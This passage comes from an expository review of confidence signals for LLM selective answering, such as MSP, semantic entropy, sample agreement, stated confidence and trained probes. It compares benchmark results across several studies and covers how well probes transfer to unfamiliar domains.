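The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues compares more than two dozen signals. For question answering, it uses TriviaQA, MMLU, CoQA (questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school math problems), with up to 2,000 questions from each set and 100 per subject from MMLU. These are some of the PRRs for two base models, with Stable LM 2 12B first and Mistral-7B second:

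| Signal | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 |
| P(True) | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.29 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.00 |

Pairwise agreement is the average similarity over all pairs of K sampled answers,

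$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij},$$

where s is the probability, according to an entailment model, that one answer entails the other, averaged over the two directions. If ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the score is (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.54. The method doesn't have to decide whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" belong in the same group. It can give the pair a similarity of about one half, because only the full date entails the other.

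Pairwise agreement did best on TriviaQA and CoQA, but MSP did much better than it on MMLU. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, which leaves little room for answers to vary. Also, a handful of samples can only roughly estimate the probabilities of the answer letters, which the model already provides. MSP tied for the highest average PRR across all four question sets in both models.

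Semantic entropy did worse than MSP everywhere except on GSM8K, which seems to contradict its good results in earlier studies. One reason is that those studies used different baselines. Vashurin and colleagues point out that many papers, including Kuhn and colleagues', leave out MSP and compare new signals with other entropy scores that are often weaker. Another reason is the length of the answers, as these PRRs for the same two models show:

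| Characters in the answer | MSP | Semantic entropy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

MSP leads for the shortest answers but falls far behind for long ones, which the model could have worded in many ways. The table also includes translations and summaries, so the type of task changes along with the length.

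Claim-conditioned probability, a token-based signal in the benchmark, is meant to remove the effect of wording. It uses an entailment model to classify each candidate token at a position as preserving the meaning, contradicting it, or doing neither. It then divides the total probability of the tokens that preserve the meaning by the total for those that preserve or contradict it. Suppose that after "The capital is" a model puts 0.60 on "Canberra", 0.20 on "Sydney" and 0.15 on "the". The word "the" does neither and is left out, so the score for "Canberra" is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. This signal tied with MSP on average for question answering. It did better at finding false claims in biographies written by a chat version of Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for MSP and 0.62 for P(True).

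Vashurin and colleagues also tested chat models using only their text. These are PRRs for GPT-4o-mini:

| Signal | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy, from counts | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence, in a second reply | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Stated confidence, after reasoning | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| P(True), from repeated replies | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

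Agreement again did best on CoQA and TriviaQA, but stated confidence did better on MMLU. The chat version of Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, while for Stable LM the best agreement and stated confidence signals tied on MMLU. Averaged over the three question sets, the best form of stated confidence was slightly behind the best agreement signal for GPT-4o-mini (0.40 against 0.42), and further behind for Mistral (0.31 against 0.36) and Stable LM (0.25 against 0.38). Stated confidence used different prompts from the other signals, so the signals didn't score exactly the same answers.

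LM-Polygraph has no probe trained on correctness. Some of its signals use activations, but only to measure how far an answer lies from typical training examples. For Mistral-7B, the simplest of these signals had a PRR of −0.14 on TriviaQA and −0.04 on MMLU. An unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong, so activations seem to need correctness labels to be useful here.

### Probes compared with signals read from the question

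Trained probes did best in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), which compared signals on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. In one task, the signals had to separate true statements from false ones. Half of the statements were facts from a database, and the other half were facts with one part replaced by something of the same type, as in the claim that Victor Hugo was born in China. In the other task, the signals had to predict whether a model's greedy answer to a PopQA question would be correct. The probes were small neural networks that read the activations at the 24th layer and were trained on about 54,000 statements for the first task and 11,000 questions for the second.

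Mahaut and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct, which is 1 minus risk, and recall is the share of correct items that are accepted. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of all items that are correct, which was 0.5 for the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 for PopQA, depending on the model.

On the statements, the probe's AUPRC averaged about 0.3 higher than that of the statement's own token probability. Only stated confidence from the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B came close to the probe. On PopQA, the probe was far ahead for every model, and the other signals were mostly near or below chance.

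The PopQA result provides little evidence about selective answering, however, because most of the signals were computed without an answer. The token-probability score was the average log-probability of the question's own tokens, and for stated confidence the model was asked whether it could answer the question. This is a fair test of declining before generation, but it leaves out any information the answer itself could provide. The statements task did include a claim to judge, but random swaps usually produce less plausible errors than a model's own mistakes.

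In Mahaut and colleagues' test on PopQA, agreement was the only signal that used generated answers, and it also did poorly. This result is hard to reconcile with Gabriel and Wang's AUROC of 0.84 for agreement in meaning on the same question set. Mahaut and colleagues let each sample run to 25 tokens, although the reference answers were only two to five tokens long, so part of the variation they measured may have come from extra text.

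They also tested whether rewording a statement changed its probe score. Another model wrote paraphrases of each statement, and they kept those with the same meaning, about eight per statement on average. Many facts got nearly the same score in every wording, but for others the standard deviation was as high as 0.5, as it would be if half the wordings scored near 0 and half near 1. The AUPRC barely changed when they replaced every statement or question with a paraphrase. A system can therefore have the same overall risk and coverage under different wordings but decline different questions, so two users who ask for the same fact may not both get an answer.

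### Better answers and better abstention

A model trained to abstain can have a lower risk than a system with a threshold either because it is better at choosing which questions to decline or because it gives better answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which reasoned before answering, on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 9,011 from PopQA and 11,313 from TriviaQA.

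Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. Training may correct some of these answers and spoil others. The system then withholds answers until it has a coverage of c. The remaining errors are the original ones, minus the net number that training corrected, minus the wrong answers withheld. Dividing by the cN questions answered gives the risk:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

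Here G_ans, or answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, or distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld answers that the original model got wrong. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero. In the ten-question example at the start, a threshold of 0.60 withheld four answers, three of them wrong, so G_dis is 0.75. With r₀ = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the risk is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17, as before.

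Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that coverage matched that of a model trained to abstain with TruthRL. The table gives the percentage of withheld answers that were wrong, averaged over the three models. The values for the probe and for declining at random follow from the published figures. When a model declines at random, this percentage equals its overall error rate.

| Choice of answers to withhold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | Average |
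|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (implied) | 60 | 74 | 31 | 55 |
| Mean log-probability | 64.2 | 74.9 | 39.3 | 59.5 |
| P(True) | 76.6 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 83.6 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 84.6 |
| Probe (implied) | 85 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| TruthRL | 83.5 | 89.2 | 80.2 | 84.3 |

For deciding which answers to withhold, semantic entropy worked as well as TruthRL, which trains the model to abstain. TruthRL still had a lower average risk (26.9%, against 31.3% for semantic entropy) because training had also improved the model's answers. Its G_ans was positive in all nine combinations of model and question set and averaged 5.1 percentage points.

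The random row shows that a high share of wrong answers among those withheld can be easy to achieve. On PopQA, 74.9% of the answers withheld using mean log-probability were wrong, but random choice would have done about as well. For the two Qwen models, mean log-probability did slightly worse than random. The score covered only the tokens of the final answer, after the model had reasoned, so the reasoning had probably already pushed most answers towards a probability of 1. The differences between the signals are much clearer on TriviaQA because the models got most of its questions right.

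### Semantic entropy and probes at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues also compared risk at the coverage of two other models trained to abstain. One used R-Tuning and the other UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. They then repeated the comparison after training the original models only for accuracy, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. These are average risks over the nine combinations, in percent:

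| Coverage matched to | Risk of that model | Entropy, original model | Probe, original model | Entropy, after accuracy training | Probe, after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (43%) | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL (56%) | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO (41%) | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

On the original models, semantic entropy was slightly ahead of the probe on average. The probe had the advantage of learning from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled answers from the training split of the same question set, while semantic entropy used no labels. The near tie therefore doesn't suggest that probes would keep up on other kinds of questions. Semantic entropy had the advantage of ten extra samples per question. After accuracy training, the probe was ahead by one to three points.

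The table also shows whether selective answering makes more mistakes than abstention training at the same coverage. Even without accuracy training, both signals had a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL, which was tested with three different rewards for abstaining, was harder to match. The system that combined accuracy training with a probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. On Qwen3-8B its risk was 5.1 points lower, but on the other two models TruthRL's risk was lower by an average of 0.3 points.

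Two choices in the evaluation could affect these figures. The model used to grade the answers agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it marked a correct answer wrong, so the published risks may be somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues also excluded questions on which any method produced an unusable output, which happened mostly with the original models. A developer using those models would need another way to handle such failures.

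### What accuracy training did to the signals

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine combinations. At the same coverage, it lowered the risk with semantic entropy or a probe in 81 of 90 comparisons. The average reduction across all 90 was 3.6 points.

Untrained signals often became worse at ranking, however, and this could cancel the gain in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, at 33% coverage, the risk with semantic entropy rose from 34.5% to 40.6%, even though the model answered more questions correctly after training. The risk with Zhang and colleagues' refitted probe fell from 38.7% to 31.1%. The trained model may have repeated more of its mistakes in every sample, but the experiments don't test this.

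AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and signal. In some of these, it improved even though AUROC fell, because AURC also depends on accuracy. A developer who looks only at AURC after an update could therefore miss that a signal has become worse at ranking.

Zhang and colleagues also added a probe to a version of Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL and used it to withhold some of the answers the model would have given. On TriviaQA, this system did about as well as accuracy training with a probe. On the other two question sets, it was sometimes better at low coverage but worse near the coverage the model had learned from TruthRL. Training a model to abstain may therefore help at low coverage in ways the averages above don't show.

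### A pre-registered audit of three signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, committed to their hypotheses and pass rules in advance, which reduced the risk of reporting a combination of signal and measure that just happened to work. They studied five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions: two from PopQA (popular and obscure subjects), one from SimpleQA, one from GSM8K and two from MATH (easy and hard problems).

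They compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples and a probe that read the activations at the end of the question. The stated confidence was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to fixed probabilities. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They rescaled the signals separately for each combination of model and question set, and got these results with ten bins:

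| Signal | Resolution | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.147 |
| Probe | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.152 |
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.171 |

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different scores. With 28% of answers correct, a perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.202, so even agreement reached less than a third of the maximum. Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst resolution. After rescaling, its values stayed close to the models' average accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations behind these figures they never exceeded 0.5. With a threshold above 0.5, the models would have declined every question in those nine.

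The table may even overstate the resolution of stated confidence. A signal that assigned every answer in a combination that combination's average accuracy would have some resolution in the pooled data, because the models did better on some question sets than on others. Ghosh and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after rescaling, and they attribute most of the rise to these differences in difficulty. Part of each signal's resolution therefore probably reflects differences between easy and hard question sets, which don't help in deciding which questions to answer within a single set.

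The registered prediction was that agreement would be the best calibrated, followed by the probe and then stated confidence, but the results did not support it. On the larger set of test questions, where each signal covered a different selection, the three had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, and the gap between best and worst was too small to distinguish from zero. Agreement did better only in resolution and the Brier score.

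#### Three ways of asking for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues also asked each model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and offered it a choice between answering and passing. In the choice, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and passing earned 0. They had required rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the three formats to treat stated confidence as a stable property of the model. The results were far lower:

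| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and choice to answer | −0.07 |
| Label and choice to answer | 0.25 |

The models gave a confidence number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The break-even probability for these payoffs is 2/3, so going by these numbers, the models should have answered every time, but they declined 27% of these questions. Kumaran found low correlations between labels and numbers in larger models, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to small ones.

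#### What the probe had learned

Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe in this audit to predict whether the semantic entropy of ten samples would be above the median for that model and question set, not whether the answer would be correct. Agreement is computed directly from such samples, while the probe has to predict their entropy from the question alone. Agreement's better performance is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about probes that learn from correctness labels after the model has answered.

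As a control, they trained a classifier on the words of the question to make the same prediction. They compared it with the probe at 21 depths in the model, in 24 combinations of model and question set. These are average AUROCs:

| Questions | Words only | Probe, earliest useful layer | Probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (11 combinations) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical (13 combinations) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

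The earliest useful layer is the first where the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two successive depths. For factual questions, this was usually one of the first two layers. In nine of the 11 combinations, though, the probe did no better there than the words-only classifier, so the early signal may reflect only the question's topic or wording.

The probe's true advantage over the words-only classifier is probably smaller than the best-layer results in the table suggest. Ghosh and colleagues kept only combinations where the probe beat that classifier at some depth, and they picked the best of 21 depths on the same data, with about 100 questions in most cases.

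The audit covers one family of small models, and its main comparison uses only ten of the 30 combinations. The base model was excluded because it used essentially two of the five labels. The registration makes selective reporting of a favourable outcome less likely, but the sample is still narrow.

### Why the studies disagree

Findings on token probability differ largely because some models reasoned before answering and others didn't. In LM-Polygraph, base models gave short answers directly, and MSP was among the best signals. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the models reasoned first, and the probability of the final answer was barely better than chance. Mahaut and colleagues didn't score the answer's tokens in their PopQA test. These results are compatible, and they suggest using token probability mainly for short answers given without reasoning.

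P(True) was close to useless for the base models in LM-Polygraph, and Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to recognize gaps in their knowledge. But P(True) clearly beat random selection in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used models of similar size. The lack of instruction tuning is a more likely explanation. On TriviaQA, P(True) had a PRR of −0.12 for the base version of Mistral-7B and 0.35 for the chat version, though the chat figure came from counting repeated replies. Mahaut and colleagues also found that asking a model to judge a statement always worked better with the instruction-tuned version than with the base version.

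How well probes did depends on what they learned to predict. Those trained on correctness labels did well. The audit's probe, which predicted disagreement, came second to agreement itself. Signals that only detect unusual activations were of little use for deciding when to abstain in these tests.

Agreement among samples performs most consistently on open factual questions. It works less well on multiple choice, where samples add little to the probabilities of the answer letters, and with models whose training has made them repeat their mistakes across samples. On average, a correctness probe can match or beat it when the developer has enough labelled answers from the same source as the test questions. Stated confidence ranks first mainly on MMLU with chat models, or when a study ranks signals by ECE.

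The table adds three comparisons from earlier sections and lists what each study ranks first by a measure of discrimination or risk:

| Study | Models | Questions | Ranked first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashurin and colleagues, token probabilities available | Two open base models, 7 and 12 billion | TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU, GSM8K | MSP, tied on average; pairwise agreement on TriviaQA and CoQA | No correctness probe |
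| Vashurin and colleagues, text only | Two open chat models and GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU | Agreement on average; stated confidence on MMLU, with one tie | Prompts differed between signals |
| Mahaut and colleagues | Eight open models, 7 to 47 billion | True or false statements, PopQA | Correctness probe | Most signals saw only the question on PopQA |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six open chat models, 7 to 70 billion | Five sets, answers in full sentences | Semantic entropy | Long wording favours grouping by meaning |
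| Gabriel and Wang | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion | PopQA, TriviaQA | First-token confidence, just ahead of agreement | No MSP or P(True) |
| Kumaran | Four models, including GPT-4o | Multiple choice without reasoning | Token probability, ahead of stated confidence | No sampling signal |
| Zhang and colleagues, original models | Three open models, 7 to 8 billion | Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, almost tied with the probe | Probe learned from the same question sets |
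| Zhang and colleagues, after accuracy training | The same three models | The same three sets | Correctness probe | New probe and labels for each trained model |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion | Facts and mathematics | Agreement among samples | Probe predicted disagreement, not correctness |

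## How the rankings change on unfamiliar domains

A correctness probe can match or beat every untrained signal on questions similar to its training data. But developers rarely control what users ask, and they may have no labelled answers from the right domain when a system launches. They must then choose between a probe trained on another domain and a signal that needs no training.

### Why a trained signal should lose more

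Any signal can get worse in a new domain. If a model has learned many medical myths, its confident medical answers will often be wrong, and MSP, probes and agreement among samples may all rank its answers badly. Probes also learn every pattern that separates correct from wrong answers in their training data, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

A probe that has learned that answers about famous actors are usually right may give a high score to an answer about which illness an actor died of, because the question mentions an actor, even if the model is poor at medical questions. This error can't occur with MSP, because its formula contains nothing about which topics go with correct answers.

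Among untrained signals, MSP works only if a doubtful answer also has improbable wording, and agreement works only if a question has a single right answer. A new domain can break these conditions too, but they don't depend on where a developer collected labels.

### A fixed test with five sources of training data

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to measure how much they lose. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test questions fixed and changes the training data. Three test sets have short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and CoQA), averaging about two words. The other three have answers averaging about 37 words: PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, and two sets of news articles to summarize. Every probe learns from 1,800 answers. For a probe tested on TriviaQA, these come from one of five sources:

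- **Same set:** TriviaQA itself.
- **Leave-one-out:** 200 answers from each of nine other sets, which include both questions and summaries.
- **One question set:** MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions.
- **Three summary sets:** summaries of news articles and conversations.
- **One summary set:** summaries of conversations only.

These are PRRs averaged over the three short-answer sets, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Gemma-2-9B second:

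| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Attention-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.66 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.34 |
| One question set | 0.26 / 0.11 | −0.12 / −0.03 | 0.24 / 0.18 |
| Three summary sets | 0.35 / 0.30 | −0.14 / 0.06 | 0.16 / −0.11 |
| One summary set | 0.32 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

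The first two probes are small neural networks that read activations from one layer. The third reads attention patterns and token probabilities.

MSP needs no training data, so its PRR is the same in every setting, 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. On Llama, the middle-layer probe beats MSP when its training data match the test but loses in all four other settings. Semantic entropy, at 0.51 and 0.53, also beats this probe in those four. After a shift, only a hybrid that includes MSP exceeds MSP alone, and only for Llama in the leave-one-out setting (0.59).

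MSP's performance varies across datasets, even though its figure is constant in this experiment. For Llama, MSP's PRR was 0.69 on TriviaQA, 0.58 on SciQ and 0.45 on CoQA. The experiment tests whether a probe trained on other data ranks a given set of answers better than a signal that needs no probe.

The five sources also can't be ordered neatly by their distance from the test data. Probes for short questions worked better when trained on three sets of summaries than on one set of medical questions, even though medical questions are more similar to short questions. Variety in the training data may explain part of this. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in diversity, answer length, domain and difficulty all at once.

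More data did not solve the problem either. On a smaller version of the test (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA), quadrupling the labels raised the middle-layer probe's leave-one-out PRR from 0.36 to 0.40, and its PRR after training on summaries from 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are hard to distinguish from chance. When the team repeated the original runs with five random seeds, the averages were 0.31 and 0.22, so the main results may slightly overstate this probe's performance.

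### Long answers and the choice of label

On long answers, the middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.32 for both models with matching training data, and between −0.05 and 0.12 in the other settings. None of the nine untrained signals averaged more than 0.10. MSP scored −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, and semantic entropy scored 0.04 and 0.06. A probe from earlier work, trained on 10,000 mostly long texts with labels for individual names and facts, scored −0.02 with Llama. That test was hard for the probe because it had to score whole answers, though it was designed to score single items.

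Some of this failure may come from the labels. The main results label answers with AlignScore, which gives each answer a graded score by comparing it with a reference. One of the researchers chose the better answer in 50 pairs of news summaries without seeing the automatic scores. On a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with these choices was 0.32 for AlignScore, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.56, and 0.52 for GPT-5 acting as a judge. Because both labels agree imperfectly with the researcher's choices, even a perfect confidence signal could look mediocre when measured against either one.

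PubMedQA shows how much the label can matter. Here are the PRRs of Llama's middle-layer probe on that set, for each combination of training and test labels:

| Training labels | Test labels | Same set | Leave-one-out | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
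| GPT-5 judge | GPT-5 judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Probes appear to transfer fairly well to long answers in the last row, but hardly at all in the first. The two labels seem to measure different things. Some of Llama's replies to PubMedQA were a bare yes or no, and AlignScore tends to give these low scores. A probe trained on AlignScore could therefore learn partly to recognize replies without an explanation, though Stacey and colleagues found that separating these from replies with an explanation wasn't enough for good performance.

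The choice of correctness label matters less for short answers. With GPT-5's verdicts as the test labels, Llama's middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.68 with matching training data and between 0.31 and 0.55 with other training data, so it still lost between a fifth and just over half of its PRR. Training on GPT-5's verdicts as well gave better results on SciQ and TriviaQA. The PRR there was 0.86 with matching data, 0.72 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.55 after training on summaries.

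### The information remains, but its direction changes

A probe could fail on new questions because the activations contain no information about correctness, or because that information is somewhere the probe doesn't read. Stacey and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Linear probes trained separately on each question set could still predict correctness on that set, so the information was still there.

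They also compressed Llama's activations at layer 16 to the two dimensions that best predicted AlignScore in the training data, then checked how well the result predicted AlignScore on the test questions. These are the rank correlations on the test sets:

| Training data | SciQ | TriviaQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Three summary sets | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.09 |

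For the summaries, the correlation on the training data was 0.55, so the model had learned a real pattern. That pattern was much weaker on short questions and absent on PubMedQA.

A simplified case shows how a change of direction reduces discrimination. Let Δ be the average activation vector of correct answers minus that of wrong answers in the new domain. Suppose both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation τ in every direction. If θ is the angle between Δ and the probe's weights, then

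$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two groups are 1.5 standard deviations apart, a probe pointing exactly along Δ has an AUROC of 0.86. At 60 degrees it has 0.70, at 90 degrees 0.50, and at 120 degrees 0.30. The groups are equally far apart in all four cases, so a new probe trained on the new domain would get back to 0.86. The old probe can end up worse than chance, as the last-layer probe did in some of the settings above.

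### Choices that matter only after the shift

Several decisions that barely affect a probe on familiar questions have a large effect on unfamiliar ones. The following PRRs are averages over six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA:

| Activations the probe reads | Same set | Leave-one-out | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
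| Last layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On held-out questions from the training set, these three options differ by at most 0.04, so a developer might reasonably pick the simplest. After training on summaries, the best option is ahead by 0.12 to 0.15. The middle layers worked best for five of the six models, but later layers worked better for a small Qwen model.

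The size of the classifier mattered little. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, the standard four-layer network scored 0.58, 0.29 and 0.25 in these three settings, and a linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.52, 0.24 and 0.26. A linear probe fitted by solving the least-squares equations directly did much worse, at 0.39, 0.12 and 0.05. Srey and colleagues compared probe inputs on other models and question sets, and found that larger classifiers generally transferred worse.

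### Hybrid Back-Off

Since MSP did better on unfamiliar short answers and the probe sometimes did better on familiar ones, a system could use each where it works. Stacey and colleagues propose a simple version called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an answer's activations v lie from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)},$$

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ their covariance. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little.

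The method then ranks this distance among those of the N training answers. If the rank is r, then R = r/(N + 1) is close to 0 for an answer near the centre of the training data and close to 1 for one at the edge. R determines the weight W on MSP in the combined uncertainty score U:

$$W = \min(1,\ R + 0.5), \qquad U = (1-W)\,U_{\text{probe}} + W\,U_{\text{MSP}}.$$

Both uncertainties are ranks within the test set, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has R = 0.2, and its uncertainty rank is 0.9 under the probe and 0.4 under MSP. The weight on MSP is 0.7, so the combined score is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.55. For an answer with R = 0.6, only MSP counts. Half of the training answers also fall in the range where only MSP counts, so the method doesn't use the probe for many familiar questions either.

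With matching training data, Hybrid Back-Off had a PRR of 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma on short answers, better than either of its parts alone. In the leave-one-out setting it scored 0.61 for both models, which beat MSP for Llama (0.57) but not for Gemma (0.64). In the three remaining settings its PRR was the same as MSP's, because nearly every test answer was so far from the training data that the method switched the probe off. This keeps an unreliable probe from lowering the score, but the method gains nothing from the probe in those settings. Older hybrids by another group did much worse there, with PRRs as low as −0.18. One of them used MSP alone for familiar answers and added the trained signal for unfamiliar ones, where that signal is weakest.

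Hybrid Back-Off fails on long answers because MSP does. With matching training data, it scored 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, while the probe alone scored 0.32 for both. Computing its ranks also requires the whole test set in advance, so a live system would need a stored collection of earlier answers to rank each new one against. The team used SciQ to choose between two versions of the method, and SciQ is also one of the test sets, but the Llama results barely change when it is excluded.

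### Activations lose their lead to a few summary numbers

Srey and colleagues changed the amount of information a probe gets as well as its training data. Their seven sets fall into three groups: short questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-no questions and multiple choice. They trained a linear probe on one set and tested it on another, either in the same group or in a different one. These are average AUROCs for Qwen3-8B:

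| Input to the probe | Other set, same group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the question relative to earlier answer tokens | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations of the last token at the last layer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance (three numbers) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Spread across layers (one number) | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Raw attention and activations keep their lead when a probe is tested within the same group, but lose it when the type of question changes. Raw attention then falls from first place almost to chance. Internal variance, which was well behind activations in the in-distribution comparison, hardly changes.

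Internal variance consists of the average token entropy and two measures of how much a model's layers differ in how they represent the answer. One of these measures is circular variance. If h is the average activation vector of the answer's tokens at layer l, and layer 0 is the model's input representation, it is

$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{h_l}{\lVert h_l\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

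One measure is 0 if the vectors at all layers point the same way, and 0.29 for two layers at right angles. The other measure, the spread across layers in the table, is based on the determinant of the covariance between layers. A probe with only three weights to fit has little capacity to learn which topics or formats go with correct answers.

A linear probe with a single input can still fail badly. Training only determines whether a higher value means a better or a worse answer, and a change of sign reverses the whole ranking. If circular variance ranks a set of answers with an AUROC of 0.70 under one sign, its AUROC is 0.30 under the other. Srey and colleagues found nearly reversed rankings when they trained such probes on different sets and tested them on the same one. Some of these probes even appeared to improve on unfamiliar questions, because training on a different set happened to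 produce the right sign when training on the matching set had not.

The same effect can make token probabilities look fragile when they aren't. In this experiment, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.39 on other sets in the same group and 0.42 in other groups. Srey and colleagues fed entropy to a trained probe, which could learn to treat higher entropy as more confidence, whereas a developer using entropy as an untrained signal would always treat it as less. Their results therefore don't contradict MSP's good performance in ProbeDrift.

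With Gemma-3-12B, activations and attention again lost most of their lead, but the order of the other inputs changed considerably. The results support using a small number of inputs but don't identify one that will transfer best in every model.

### From short benchmarks to open-ended text

A developer of a writing assistant might have thousands of labelled benchmark answers but no labelled examples of the assistant's own writing. To test this case, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 pooled answers from the seven benchmarks. They then asked three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters to write about 500 people, places, works and events. A language model split each text into single factual claims, and a second model judged whether each claim was true.

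For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 claims from one set of biographies. They also tested signals that needed no labels, including semantic entropy from five samples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models, first on those biographies and then on eight other sets, which covered more biographies as well as artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and films:

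| Signal | Training data | Biographies | Eight other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token activations | Biographies | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Last-token activations | Benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Internal variance | Biographies | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Internal variance | Benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Average token entropy | None | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.71 | 0.64 |

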